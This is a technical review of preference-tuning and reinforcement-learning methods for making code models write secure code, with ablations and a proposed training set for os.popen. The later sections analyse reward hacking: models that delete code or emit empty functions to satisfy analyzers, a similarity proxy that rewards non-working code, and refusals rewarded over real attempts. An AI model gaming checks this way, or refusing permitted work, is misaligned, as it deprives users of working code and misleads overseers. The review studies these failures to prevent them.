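The team removed parts of the method from StarCoder2's training, one at a time. In the table, "insecure" is the share of programs on the SecurityEval benchmark in which CodeQL or Bandit found any issue.

| Version of StarCoder2 | Insecure | HumanEvalX Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full LPO | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| Without localization (the masks) | 32.0% | 38.3% |
| Without the regularizer | 8.0% | 27.4% |
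| Without the security reasoning | 12.2% | 18.8% |
| Without the first stage of fine-tuning | 12.1% | 35.5% |
| Fine-tuning only | 31.6% | 38.2% |
| Untuned | 56.3% | 33.2% |

Without the masks, the share of insecure programs almost triples, but Pass@1 falls by only 0.6 points, or about one problem out of 164. The paper's text describes general coding ability as significantly worse without localization, but these figures don't support that claim.

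The comparison overstates the benefit of the masks because the version without them also has no regularizer. When every token counts as a security token, none are left for the regularizer to act on, and the paper treats this version as equivalent to SimPO. It is fairer to compare it with the version that has masks but no regularizer, which used the same β and γ. Adding masks alone cuts the insecure share from 32.0% to 8.0% but also lowers Pass@1 from 38.3% to 27.4%. On this evidence, concentrating the loss on security tokens damages general coding ability unless something else protects it.

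In full LPO, the regularizer provides that protection. With it, Pass@1 recovers by 11.5 points and the insecurity rate rises by 3.4 points. Some of the difference may be due to full LPO's larger β and γ. The 8.0% insecurity rate without the regularizer may also be too favourable, because training without it can produce code that doesn't parse, which the rate excludes.

Removing the reasoning from training gives the lowest Pass@1, 18.8%, even though the preference part of the loss ignores the reasoning text. According to the paper, reasoning keeps the model from over-optimizing for security. The test prompts suggest another possible explanation. On the security benchmarks, the prompt ends with a heading that asks for security reasoning, so the model reasons before it writes code. On HumanEvalX, the prompt opens a code block, and the model starts programming immediately. A model trained with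 reasoning therefore solves ordinary problems in a different format from the one used in its security training. Removing the reasoning probably makes the two formats much more alike, which would expose ordinary answers to the full effect of the security loss.

The 11.4% and the 38.9% come from the same model, prompted in two different ways. To get the low rate of insecure code, a developer has to ask for the reasoning first, and the paper gives no HumanEvalX score with that prompt.

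### A parallel from debugging

Masks can leave the rest of a program unprotected. IterPref, Wu and colleagues' debugging-based method for ordinary bugs, masks only the failing program, so the model learns from all of the corrected one. This serves much the same purpose as LPO's regularizer.

IterPref also tried masking both programs, but the resulting models lost too much basic coding ability to be benchmarked properly. LPO without its regularizer also lost coding ability, but less.

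The mask also had to be precise. When the team extended it on the failing program by one or two lines on either side of the change, CodeQwen1.5-7B's average on HumanEval and MBPP dropped from 82.2% to 76.4%, below the untuned model's 77.7%. However, most of the benefit came from good examples. Plain fine-tuning on the corrected programs raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's average from 63.6% to 80.4%, and IterPref raised it only slightly further, to 81.9%.

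The parallel with debugging is limited because some of the marked tokens in a security pair may be harmless. The `popen` call in the ping example would have been safe with a fixed command. A debugging pair, by contrast, comes with unit tests that the rejected program failed, so penalising the changed lines mostly penalises real errors.

### LPO against plain fine-tuning

The first stage of LPO is fine-tuning on the same data, so the difference between the results for fine-tuning alone and for full LPO measures any loss of function from the second stage. The paper reports both results for four models. MBXP is a version of the MBPP problems.

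| Model | Insecure, fine-tuned → LPO | HumanEvalX Pass@1, untuned → fine-tuned → LPO | MBXP Pass@1, untuned → fine-tuned → LPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 29.3% → 20.9% | 47.0% → 50.5% → 51.3% | 42.8% → 57.5% → 57.2% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 31.1% → 15.6% | 30.4% → 36.5% → 37.2% | 36.1% → 44.3% → 40.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 27.4% → 14.7% | 27.4% → 37.1% → 28.7% | 32.5% → 45.5% → 42.1% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 31.6% → 11.4% | 33.2% → 38.2% → 38.9% | 42.1% → 47.5% → 44.9% |

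LPO cuts the share of insecure programs by a quarter to two thirds. On HumanEvalX, three of the four models keep their gains from fine-tuning, but Mistral falls from 37.1% to 28.7%, losing nearly all of its gain. On MBXP, all four models score lower than they did with plain fine-tuning, though Phi-2 only barely.

Mistral's accuracy drops less when it gets five attempts per problem. Its Pass@5 on HumanEvalX falls from 51.2% to 49.4%, so it can still solve nearly as many problems, but less reliably. CodeLlama's Pass@1 instead rises slightly while its Pass@5 drops from 58.5% to 53.0%, a milder version of its pattern under ProSec.

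*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of code models, simplifies these results by crediting LPO with reducing security issues by 19% to 40% "while simultaneously improving general code quality". Code quality does improve over the untuned models, but nearly all of the gain comes from the fine-tuning stage, and the LPO stage then reverses some of it. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* is more cautious, acknowledging in its analysis that strong alignment can trade utility for security.

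### The mask falls on popen itself

The LPO paper gives the `popen` problem as a reason to localize the loss, but in the ping example the localized loss still applies to the word `popen`. Masking excludes the code around the call from the loss, but not the call itself.

The regularizer can't make up for this, because it covers only the unmarked tokens of the secure answer. When the fix replaces `os.popen`, the name doesn't occur in that answer, so no term of the loss helps keep it available. SVEN's KL term is somewhat better because it preserves the probability of every token at each unmarked position, including tokens that the program doesn't use. If `popen` was a plausible alternative at one of those positions, it would remain one. But the KL term applies only to programs in the training set, and it doesn't cover marked positions either.

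Training the toy model in the previous section is equivalent to using a perfectly masked loss, since it trains only the decision whether to write `popen`. The model's harmless use of `popen` still fell, because a mask controls which tokens in an answer produce the training signal but not which other requests the training affects.

LPO's settings may even strengthen the suppression. Both SimPO and LPO push down a rejected token's score in proportion to β·σ(γ − Δ), where Δ is calculated over all tokens for SimPO and over marked tokens for LPO. If Δ starts at 0, this factor is 2 × 0.62 = 1.2 with SimPO's settings and 10 × 0.996 = 10 with LPO's. With the same learning rate and program length, each LPO training step would therefore initially push `popen` down about eight times as hard as a SimPO step.

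There is some evidence that LPO reduces types of weakness that are absent from its training data. The team removed from DiSCo every pair whose weakness type appears in either of two test sets, then trained StarCoder2 on the rest. Its share of insecure code on SecurityEval was 16.6%, compared with 11.4% after training on the full data and 31.6% after fine-tuning alone on the full data. The paper attributes this transfer to the breadth of the data, and related weaknesses do overlap. The transfer is good for security, but a general tendency to avoid risky functions would also produce it.

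Masked training doesn't always improve security on weakness types missing from its data, though. When He and colleagues tested SafeCoder on such types, only Mistral clearly improved, while the other three models barely improved or got slightly worse. SVEN did better, raising CodeGen's security rate on four untrained types from 53.4% to 77.1%.

None of these results includes a count of `popen` calls, so LPO's effect on requests for tools like the administrator's is unknown. A model could keep its 38.9% on HumanEvalX whether it failed every such request or handled them as well as before.

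The survey suggests that the next step after token masks is alignment at the level of syntax trees, which represent a program's grammatical structure. This could produce tidier masks, for example by treating a whole function call as one unit. But the tree also includes the name of the called function, so comparing trees would still mark `popen` whenever the fix replaces it.

The choice of fix makes more difference. Suppose the secure program keeps the call and quotes the input:

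```
Secure:
return os.popen("ping -c 1 " + shlex.quote(host)).read()
                               ^^^^^^^^^^^^    ^
```

This version only adds tokens to the insecure line, so m⁻ is empty and `popen` is unmarked. LPO then makes the quoting more probable, and its regularizer makes `popen` slightly more probable too. LPO can therefore suppress a function or support it, depending on how the preferred program repairs the flaw. SVEN would mark the entire insecure line, including `popen`, though its KL term would work against any change in the name's probability in the secure version.

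## Can training examples teach when a risky function is appropriate?

Training examples might protect `popen` if they show the model some requests where a shell is dangerous and others where it is needed. A mask cannot protect it if every repair in the training data replaces it. ProSec does part of this by training on two sets of preference pairs, one of which marks a security fix as the wrong answer.

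### ProSec's two sets of pairs

Xu and colleagues use Claude 3.5 Haiku to rewrite ordinary coding instructions, turning each into a natural-sounding task in which a programmer is likely to introduce a particular weakness. The tasks don't name the weakness or ask for insecure code. The team generates 10,000 tasks per weakness type and keeps the 2,000 most varied, at a cost of about $5 per type.

The model to be tuned then writes several programs for each task. When the analyzer finds a flaw, the model receives the finding and repairs the program, and the analyzer checks the result. Models can often fix a flaw once it is pointed out, even if they would have made the mistake unprompted. Because the model writes both the flawed and the repaired program, training stays close to the kind of code it already produces.

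An invented example shows how the two sets use the repair:

| Set | Instruction | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Ping a host that the user names | The repaired program, which passes a list | The flawed program, which uses `os.popen` |
| Ordinary | Print a host's name and address | The model's usual program | The repaired ping program |

Training on the ordinary set discourages the model from adding security fixes to programs that don't need them. It is less suited to protecting `popen`, because it rewards a harmless shell call only when a program in the set contains one. Probably few do, since ordinary instructions rarely trigger a weakness. Programs without a shell call do nothing to protect `popen`, as in the toy model of confounded data.

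The rejected program in the ordinary set was also written for a different task. A model could learn to reject it because it doesn't answer the request, without learning when a security fix is unnecessary.

### Choosing the ordinary pairs

To decide which ordinary pairs to keep, the team first trains a copy of the model on the security set alone and saves it every 100 steps, for 1,000 steps. For each saved version, they calculate the average log-probability per token of an ordinary answer and of the related repair:

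r(x, y) = (1 / n)·log P(y | x)

Here n is the number of tokens in y. The score of an ordinary pair is the Kendall rank correlation between r for the ordinary answer and −r for the repair. This correlation compares every two saved versions, counts how often the two series moved in the same direction between them, subtracts how often they moved in opposite directions, and divides by the number of comparisons. A score of 1 means that the ordinary answer became less likely every time the repair became more likely.

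With four saved versions and invented values, the calculation looks like this:

| Saved version | r, ordinary answer | r, repair | −r, repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | −0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | −0.55 | −0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | −0.53 | −0.70 | 0.70 |
| 4 | −0.60 | −0.65 | 0.65 |

The values in the last column fall throughout. The ordinary answer's value falls in five of the six comparisons but rises from version 2 to version 3. Its score is five falls minus one rise, divided by six comparisons, or 0.67. For each security pair, the team keeps the two ordinary pairs with the highest scores, then drops the lowest-scoring fifth of all the pairs that remain.

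A rank correlation ignores the size of a change, so an answer whose probability falls slightly at every step scores as high as one whose probability falls sharply. The method is also limited to the ordinary answers already available, so it cannot select one that runs a command if none of them does.

### What the ordinary pairs contribute

The team tested different mixtures on Phi-3-mini. This table measures utility on general coding problems, but when Wu and colleagues tested ProSec, such problems did not reveal losses on security tasks.

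| Training data | Vulnerable programs | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| No security tuning | 40.8% | 42.8% |
| SafeCoder's pairs | 33.1% | 43.4% |
| SafeCoder's pairs and ProSec's ordinary pairs | 34.4% | 46.1% |
| ProSec, cut to the size of SafeCoder's data | 28.9% | 47.0% |
| ProSec, full | 25.0% | 45.2% |

Adding ordinary pairs to SafeCoder's data raised utility by 2.7 points and lowered security by 1.3 points. This is the clearest evidence that the ordinary pairs help general coding, because the security examples stayed the same.

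The selection method mostly improves security. When the team kept 70% of the ordinary pairs, choosing them by score instead of at random reduced the share of vulnerable programs from 30.9% to 25.6%, but utility also fell, from 47.3% to 45.1%. They also tried a simpler score based only on whether the probability of an ordinary answer falls, regardless of what happens to the repair. Utility hardly changed (46.4% instead of 45.9%), but the share of vulnerable programs rose from 23.0% to 27.1%.

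The choice of loss also affected security. On the same data, DPO left 34.7% of programs vulnerable and SimPO left 25.4%, while utility differed by no more than a point. The team tuned the settings extensively only for SimPO, so the comparison favours it.

### A clean program that ignores the user

ProSec takes its preferred answers for the security set only from repairs. This is meant to keep out programs that pass the analyzer by ignoring the user's input, such as the directory listing with a fixed command. The flawed program and the clean one might contain these lines:

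```python
os.system("ls " + directory)    # flagged: the user supplies directory
os.system("ls /home/alice")     # not flagged: a constant command
```

A unit test would remove the second line more precisely than a rule about repairs. The constant command fails if the test uses a different directory, but a constant `uname -r` passes when the task is to report the kernel version, so that example can stay in the data as a harmless use of the shell. ProSec's filters for the security pairs check syntax, length, duplicates and analyzer findings, but they don't run the programs.

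The paper's correct answer recommends passing the arguments to `os.system` as a list, but `os.system` accepts only a single string, so the call would raise an error. Running the training examples would expose this mistake. The programmer needs `subprocess.run(["ls", "--", directory])` instead.

Repairs can also keep a risky function and make its use safe. In *Insecure Coding Habits Die Hard*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2025) collected C programs that call functions such as `malloc`, `fopen` and `system`, and repaired them automatically. If a program requested memory with `malloc` without checking whether the request succeeded, the repair kept `malloc` and added the check. They replaced `strcpy`, which copies text without checking its length, with a safer function. They tuned four models on 33,975 repaired programs, with no rejected answers.

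For StarCoder2-3B, the number of programs that compiled and had no detected flaw rose from 20 to 36 out of 68. For StarCoder2-7B, one of the two tuning methods cut the number of flaws from 44 to 8, but the share of programs that compiled also fell, from 51% to 44%. The team checked only compilation and CodeQL's findings, so the results don't show whether the programs worked as intended. The weaknesses they repaired did not include command injection.

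### How DiSCo was built

DiSCo, the dataset used for LPO, consists entirely of pairs in which the secure program is preferred. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* built it from 534 security issues, taken from MITRE's catalogue and the CodeQL and Bandit documentation, and 75 Python libraries prone to security problems. Each prompt gave GPT-4o one issue and one library, and GPT-4o returned a vulnerable program, a secure version with as few changes as possible, an explanation of each, and a short instruction. This produced 9,987 examples covering 431 weakness types and cost about $100.

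The prompt required an instruction that could lead to either program and that didn't mention the security issue. This makes the task realistic, but it leaves out what a model would need to judge a shell call. If the instruction doesn't specify who supplies a file name, the model can't learn from it that the answer depends on this.

To see how much the analyzer-guided repairs helped, the team tuned StarCoder2 on data from no, one and three rounds of refinement, and on one-round data without the answers that were still flawed:

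| Refinement | Flawed "secure" answers in the data | Insecure programs after tuning | HumanEvalX Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 30.7% | 36.1% |
| One round | 12.7% | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| Three rounds | 9.4% | 12.2% | 36.5% |
| One round, flawed answers removed | 0% | 11.7% | 37.9% |

The first round made a large difference to security. Without it, LPO did about as well as plain fine-tuning on the refined data, which left 31.6% of programs insecure. Some of the gain may come from learning to satisfy CodeQL and Bandit, because these tools guided the repairs and also graded the tuned model.

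The effect on whether code works is less certain. The drop in Pass@1 after three rounds is about four of HumanEvalX's 164 problems, which could easily be chance. A better reason to distrust repeated refinement is that the prompt contains the program and the analyzers' findings but not the original instruction, so GPT-4o may have to guess what the program is for. If the program were the administrator's tool, the prompt would not include the requirement that pipes work.

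Bandit may also keep reporting problems after the flaw is fixed, because it flags even calls that run a command without a shell. A refinement loop that treats every finding as a defect therefore can't finish while the program still runs a command.

### A repair that breaks file names

The team's example of over-engineering, in which `os.popen` became `subprocess.run` with `shlex.quote`, may be a product of this process. The full path `/usr/bin/file` in the final version is what Bandit's rule against partial paths asks for. For the name `my notes.txt`, the quotation marks that `shlex.quote` adds disappear only if a shell reads them:

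| Call | Name that `file` receives |
|---|---|
| `os.popen("file " + shlex.quote(name))` | `my notes.txt` |
| `subprocess.run(["/usr/bin/file", name])` | `my notes.txt` |
| `subprocess.run(["/usr/bin/file", shlex.quote(name)])` | `'my notes.txt'` |

Python's documentation recommends passing arguments to `subprocess` as a list because the module can then handle "any required escaping and quoting of arguments", as quoted in the bug report *Explain why it is recommended to pass args as a string*. Manual quoting is meant for commands run through a shell. Araujo (2012), in *subprocess docs should mention pipes.quote/shlex.quote*, proposed recommending `shlex.quote` specifically for people who need or want `shell=True`.

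The version from the first round of refinement also fails on `my notes.txt`, but the later repair breaks some names that used to work. `shlex.quote` puts quotation marks around any name with an accented letter, so `résumé.txt`, which worked with `os.popen`, fails after the repair.

The error handling in the repaired version doesn't catch this bug. The `file` command normally reports a missing file as ordinary output and exits with a success status, so Python raises no exception. A unit test that uses only `notes.txt` would miss the bug too. An analyzer is also unlikely to flag the call, because it is safe from injection and its only fault is that it looks for the wrong file.

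### Training on the reasoning

A preference pair shows which program is better, but the model has to infer why. DiSCo adds a short explanation, and StarCoder2 did much worse at general coding when trained without it. SecPI makes the reasoning the main part of the training data.

Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *SecPI*, tuned reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. A language model searched a tenth of a large set of ordinary Python exercises and picked out 1,327 whose solutions might contain a security weakness. Another model, DeepSeek R1, solved each one when prompted to list possible CWE weaknesses, draft working code, then check and revise the draft. The team trained each target model to produce the same reasoning and code when given the exercise without the security prompt. Tuning a model with 32 billion parameters cost less than $100 in total.

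This format can teach a model to recognize when a risk doesn't apply. In the paper's example, the reasoning covers two weaknesses and ends with the conclusion that one is relevant and the other probably isn't. A model could reason about a shell call the same way, working out who supplies the command before deciding whether to change it.

Wang and colleagues tested four models on CWEval, the benchmark with a known safe solution for every task, and on LiveCodeBench, a set of general programming problems. In the table, "secure share" is the percentage of working programs that are secure. The paper's main results leave out Pass@1 on CWEval, which equals Secure-Pass@1 divided by the secure share.

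| Model | Secure-Pass@1, CWEval | Secure share, CWEval | Pass@1, CWEval (calculated) | Pass@1, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 48.2% → 62.2% | 57.5% → 87.5% | 84% → 71% | 59.4% → 52.6% |
| Qwen 32B-D | 46.9% → 54.1% | 63.4% → 85.2% | 74% → 63% | 53.2% → 55.3% |
| Qwen 14B-D | 29.6% → 37.1% | 53.7% → 75.4% | 55% → 49% | 52.0% → 45.0% |
| Llama 70B-D | 40.8% → 49.2% | 60.9% → 79.8% | 67% → 62% | 53.8% → 55.3% |

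All four models wrote more programs that both worked and were secure, a result that neither SafeCoder nor ProSec achieved in Wu and colleagues' tests. But the share of programs that worked on CWEval fell by 5 to 13 percentage points for all four, assuming the paper calculates the secure share over all working programs together. Two of the models scored slightly higher on LiveCodeBench despite this drop on security tasks. ProSec produced a similar contrast in CodeLlama.

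One of SecPI's own experiments suggests that the security exercises are not the main cause. The team trained QwQ on three sets of exercises of equal size, using the same security prompt to generate the reasoning each time:

| Exercises | Secure share, CWEval | Pass@1, CWEval (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 57.5% | 84% |
| Security-relevant | 87.5% | 71% |
| Ordinary, not security-relevant | 83.4% | 67% |
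| Competition problems | 65.0% | 71% |

Pass@1 fell by a similar amount whatever the exercises were about. The drop could come from the habit of looking for weaknesses, which all three sets teach, or from training QwQ on text that another model wrote. When QwQ learned from its own reasoning instead of DeepSeek R1's, its calculated Pass@1 on CWEval was 76% and it lost 3.6 points on LiveCodeBench instead of 6.8. However, its secure share rose less, to 74.9%. To separate the two causes, the team would have to train QwQ on DeepSeek R1's ordinary solutions, written without the security prompt.

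The reasoning in training examples also has to include deciding whether a weakness applies. Wang and colleagues tried telling DeepSeek R1 which weaknesses each exercise involved. This approach gave the best results of all when used to prompt an untuned model, but it worked much worse than the standard prompt for generating training data, because the model's reasoning presented the listed weaknesses as requirements and skipped working out whether they applied. Examples for `popen` that begin by stating a command-injection risk would probably have the same defect.

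### A proposed set of examples for popen

The examples in this part are a proposal, and none of the teams above has trained a model on them. They use three versions of the line counter:

```python
# A: starts a shell
def count_lines(target):
    return os.popen("wc -l " + target).read()

# B: passes a list
def count_lines(target):
    return subprocess.run(["wc", "-l", "--", target],
                          capture_output=True, text=True).stdout

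# C: starts a shell, with quoting
def count_lines(target):
    return os.popen("wc -l -- " + shlex.quote(target)).read()
```

The minimal set has three preference pairs:

| Instruction | Preferred | Rejected | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visitor to a public website types the name of one file. The service can read only public files. | B | A | The visitor can add commands to A. |
| The same, but the program runs on Linux and has to call `os.popen`, because the project's tests intercept that call. | C | A | Quoting removes the flaw and keeps the function. |
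| An administrator who already has a terminal on the machine types which files to count, using wildcards, variables or `~`. The program runs with the administrator's own permissions. | A | B | B looks for a file literally named `*.log`. |

Programs A and B swap roles as the better and worse answer between the visitor's request and the administrator's. The presence of `popen` therefore no longer predicts which answer is worse, and the model has to use the instruction. In the toy model, the visitor's pair lowers the general tendency to use `popen` and the administrator's pair raises it again, so the adjustment for untrusted input has to account for the difference between the two requests.

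The training pair that uses quoting needs to specify the operating system, because `shlex.quote` can fail on Windows. The bug report *subprocess docs don't qualify the instruction to use shlex.quote by OS* includes an input that starts the Windows calculator even after `shlex.quote` has processed it.

Fixed commands such as `uname -r` should not appear as preference pairs, because replacing the shell is sound in those cases and a model shouldn't learn to avoid the replacement. Developers could instead fine-tune on the original model's working answers to such requests, keeping its mix of `os.popen` and `subprocess.run`. That would preserve the model's existing behavior without promoting the older `os.popen`.

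Three pairs would be too few for training, and rewording them to make more would create a new confound. If a shell is appropriate in every example that contains the word "administrator", the model can learn to rely on that word. The training set therefore also needs administrative programs that receive text from outsiders, like MITRE's backup application, and harmless shell calls with no administrator, such as a build tool that runs commands from the user's own configuration file.

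Many real users won't say who supplies the input. In those cases, the preferred answer should avoid using a shell if the task allows it. If the task needs a shell, the preferred program should run the command and include a comment stating who may safely call it. A refusal or an empty function would be a rejected answer.

An analyzer can't label these examples. Bandit gives program A the same high-severity finding under every instruction, so a refinement loop like DiSCo's would rewrite the administrator's program to remove the harmless use that the pair is meant to teach. Developers would have to run each program on file names with spaces and accented letters, on wildcards where the instruction allows them, and on attack inputs where an outsider supplies the text.

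It is unknown how many examples this would take. SecPI raised the secure share by more than 20 points with 437 examples, but those covered many weaknesses and weren't designed to preserve a particular function. Developers could check whether the lesson carries over to other functions by training a model on shell calls alone and testing it on `pickle.load`. This function restores saved Python objects and can run an attacker's code if the file comes from an untrusted source. If the model still avoids `pickle.load` for files that the program itself created, each risky function would need its own examples.

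## Can reinforcement learning reward code that is both secure and working?

The training methods described so far use a fixed set of programs. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new programs during training, a rule gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring programs more probable. A reward that depends only on an analyzer can teach the model to delete code, but one that also depends on unit tests can teach it that a safe shell call is acceptable where a task needs one.

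### Why a security reward alone favours deletion

Most of the methods below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of programs, and GRPO compares each program's reward rᵢ with the rest of the group:

advantage of program i = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes programs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

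Suppose the reward is 1 if an analyzer finds nothing and 0 otherwise. The model writes the administrator's tool four times. The analyzer flags three working versions because they start a shell, but not the fourth, which contains only `pass`. Subtracting the mean reward of 0.25 and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.43 gives the empty function an advantage of 1.73 and each working tool an advantage of −0.58. Repeated updates like this make the empty function more common. Once the model writes only empty functions, every reward is 1, every advantage is zero, and training no longer changes the model.

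Two teams directly observed models learning to delete code when they were rewarded for passing an analyzer. In *Secure and Useful Models are Reasonable*, Naik, Xie and colleagues trained a model to repair vulnerable code, with a reward of 1 for a repair that passed the analyzer, 0 for one that didn't, and −1 for returning no code. The model quickly learned to delete the whole program, presumably leaving just enough to count as code. In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) likewise observed that models learn that "generating no code is always 'secure.'" Neither team gives counts, and both describe the loss of whole programs, not of a particular function.

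### SecCoderX: prompts and a judge

Wu and colleagues designed SecCoderX to prevent this without unit tests, which they thought would take too much work to write for thousands of varied prompts.

The prompts are based on collections of real vulnerable code. Given a vulnerable snippet, Gemini-2.5-Pro lists five or ten projects that might contain something similar. It then randomly chooses a language for each project and writes a programming task likely to lead a programmer into the same weakness. For example, a C function for setting a server's default directory became a Python task about where a build system stores its output. This process produced about 24,000 prompts for 24 weakness types in five languages.

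A second model judges whether the code is secure. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 examples of vulnerability analysis written by GPT-4.1, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts. They preferred this model to static analyzers because it is faster and can handle code that doesn't compile. On four test sets, it caught 81% of the vulnerable programs on average, but about four in ten of the programs it flagged were clean. Such tests are hard because a clean program may be a repaired version of a vulnerable one.

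The judge receives the code and the name of the suspected weakness, but not the instruction. Its input would therefore be the same whether the administrator's tool was for trusted operators or a public web page.

### SecCoderX: the reward formula

The reward compares each new program with the answer that the untuned model gave to the same prompt. It has four components:

- **Security (r_vul)** is 2 if the judge considers the program secure and 0 otherwise.
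- **Length (r_len)** depends on the relative change in the number of lines, Δ = (new lines − old lines) / old lines. It is 1 if Δ is between −30% and +50%, −0.5 if the program is shorter than that but keeps more than half its lines, and −2 otherwise.
- **Similarity (r_ast)** runs from 0 to 1 and compares the two programs' syntax trees. It is the share of the old program's subtrees that also occur in the new one, ignoring the names of variables and functions.
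- **Format (r_fmt)** is 1 if the answer puts its code in a marked code block and 0 otherwise.

The total is

r = r_fmt + r_vul + r_len + r_vul × r_len × (1 + r_ast)

The last term gives a large bonus to programs that are secure and have an acceptable length, and a large penalty to secure programs that are too short or too long. For a 20-line reference answer, and with invented similarity scores, the totals are:

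| Judge's verdict | Lines | Δ | r_len | r_ast | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 26 | +30% | 1 | 0.8 | 7.6 |
| Secure | 12 | −40% | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Secure | 8 | −60% | −2 | 0.3 | −4.2 |
| Insecure | 20 | 0% | 1 | any | 2.0 |

An insecure program of normal length scores higher than a secure one that has lost 40% of its lines, so deleting code to make it secure no longer raises the reward. Oddly, when a secure program is too short, more similarity lowers its reward, because r_ast then multiplies a negative number. With no similarity, the 8-line program would score −3.0 instead of −4.2.

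### SecCoderX: results

Wu and colleagues report that, relative to the untuned model, the share of secure programs rose by 11% to 16% (about 5 to 8 percentage points) and the Effective Safety Rate (ESR) rose by about 10% (about 2 to 3.5 percentage points). ESR is the average functional score when insecure programs count as zero.

| Model | Secure programs | Functional score | ESR | HumanEval+ Pass@1 |
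|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 44.0% → 49.0% | 39.4% → 41.8% | 20.0% → 21.9% | 26.0% → 28.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 47.6% → 55.4% | 52.4% → 51.0% | 28.4% → 31.9% | 75.0% → 77.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 47.6% → 54.0% | 57.3% → 56.3% | 32.5% → 35.8% | 79.9% → 82.7% |

The first three scores average the results from CyberSecEval and CWEval. The functional score barely changes, whereas SafeCoder and ProSec lowered it sharply in the same tests. Pass@10 on HumanEval+, which fell steeply in CodeLlama after ProSec tuning, stays within two points for all three models.

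The security gains are less certain. On CWEval's 119 tasks, the number of secure programs rose from 28 to 29 for CodeLlama, from 39 to 50 for the smaller Qwen and from 40 to 46 for the larger one. CodeLlama's ESR on that benchmark fell by about a point.

To see what each component contributes, Wu and colleagues trained the larger Qwen model without it:

| Component removed | Secure programs | Functional score | ESR |
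|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0% | 56.3% | 35.8% |
| Security | 48.1% | 59.7% | 33.2% |
| Length | 48.3% | 57.1% | 33.5% |
| Similarity | 56.0% | 50.8% | 36.4% |
| Format | 55.4% | 54.6% | 36.4% |

Removing the length reward did not make the model start deleting functionality again. The functional score held steady, probably because the similarity reward also favours complete programs. But security fell, and Wu and colleagues suggest that the length limit helps by steering the model towards small local repairs.

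Removing the similarity reward lowered the functional score by 5.6 points but slightly raised ESR, which counts only programs that are both functional and secure. On CWEval, the part of the functional score that came from insecure programs (the functional score minus ESR) fell from 21.8 to 10.0 points, while ESR rose from 34.3 to 37.0. In this experiment, the similarity reward mostly preserved programs that worked but were insecure.

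### A proxy that never runs the code

Length and similarity are proxies for function. They work if programs that look like the old answer also behave like it, but a program can keep its shape and lose its purpose. Suppose the old answer for the administrator's tool has 20 lines, and one of them runs the command. Compare it with a replacement:

```python
output = os.popen(pipeline).read()        # runs the command
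output = html.escape(pipeline).strip()    # returns the command's own text
```

The second line never runs anything, but the two lines have the same syntax tree once the names are removed. If the rest of the program stays the same and the judge accepts it, the replacement gets the maximum reward of 8. The original gets 2 if the judge flags its shell call. A version that uses `shlex.split` and a list, and so fails on pipes, would also score close to 8.

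Wu and colleagues don't report any programs like these. The two Qwen models' functional scores on CWEval fell by only 3 to 4 points, so such programs can't have been common there. But the loss of a single function could easily go unnoticed in an average over 119 tasks.

Resemblance can also discourage a sound repair. Take a five-line program, the shortest that SecCoderX accepts as a reference, in which one line searches the kernel's messages for a word that a visitor supplies:

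```python
return os.popen("dmesg | grep -e " + word).read()
```

Replacing the shell with two connected processes takes four lines instead of one, so the program grows from five lines to eight, or by 60%. Its total reward is at most −3, compared with 2 for the vulnerable original. Adding `shlex.quote` needs only one extra line, for the import, and would earn a high reward if the judge accepted it. In this case the length limit would favor keeping `popen`. In a longer program, three more lines would make no difference, and additions don't lower the similarity score because it counts only the old program's subtrees.

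The untuned model's program may also be wrong. CodeLlama's untuned programs passed only 42% of CWEval's unit tests on average, and rewarding the tuned model for resembling the ones that failed may help preserve their bugs.

### PurpCode: rules first, then rewards

PurpCode, from the University of Illinois, trains a model that writes a security analysis before each answer. During training, it runs some of the code the model writes.

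The rule-learning stage uses supervised fine-tuning. The team gives the model a prompt, general safety rules and an explanation of the weakness that the prompt might cause. For a task that loads a YAML file, for example, the analysis should recommend `yaml.safe_load` over the riskier `yaml.load`. The model writes eight answers, and the team keeps one that passes the relevant check. The team then fine-tunes the model on that answer without the detailed hints, so that it learns to recall the rules itself.

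Reinforcement learning follows, with four kinds of prompt:

| Prompts | Number | What earns the full reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks likely to produce vulnerable code | 78,000 | The answer contains code, and Amazon's analyzer CodeGuru finds no flaw |
| Requests for help with cyberattacks | 8,000 | A language model judges the answer harmless |
| Ordinary programming tasks | 46,000 | The program passes its unit tests |
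| Questions about security | 11,000 | A language model judges the answer appropriate and not a refusal |

Liu and colleagues reduced the reward for refusing a coding task to 0.8 because the model had learned to avoid writing code. They kept it above zero because some requests should be refused and because they consider refusing better than writing vulnerable code.

The paper describes unit tests only for the ordinary tasks, not for those likely to produce vulnerable code. A program that skips the risky step can therefore earn the full reward on the tasks where functions like `popen` matter. Suppose CodeGuru accepts 30% (an invented figure) of the model's real attempts to write the administrator's tool. An attempt then earns 0.3 on average, while a refusal earns 0.8. A program that leaves out the shell and passes CodeGuru earns 1, whether or not it works.

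Some training prompts ask for a risky function by name. The paper's example of a prompt meant to produce a vulnerability asks for code that runs a shell command and requires it to use `os.system`. If CodeGuru flags every use of `os.system` that the model tries, the model can earn the full reward only by ignoring that instruction. A sound replacement may be the best answer when the input comes from an outsider, but otherwise the reward teaches the model to avoid the function.

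### PurpCode: security, coding and refusals

Liu and colleagues compared PurpCode with SafeCoder and ProSec, starting from the same model with 14 billion parameters:

| Benchmark | Untuned | SafeCoder | ProSec | PurpCode, rules only | PurpCode, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLMSec, secure | 39.6% | 97.9% | 52.1% | 54.7% | 98.4% |
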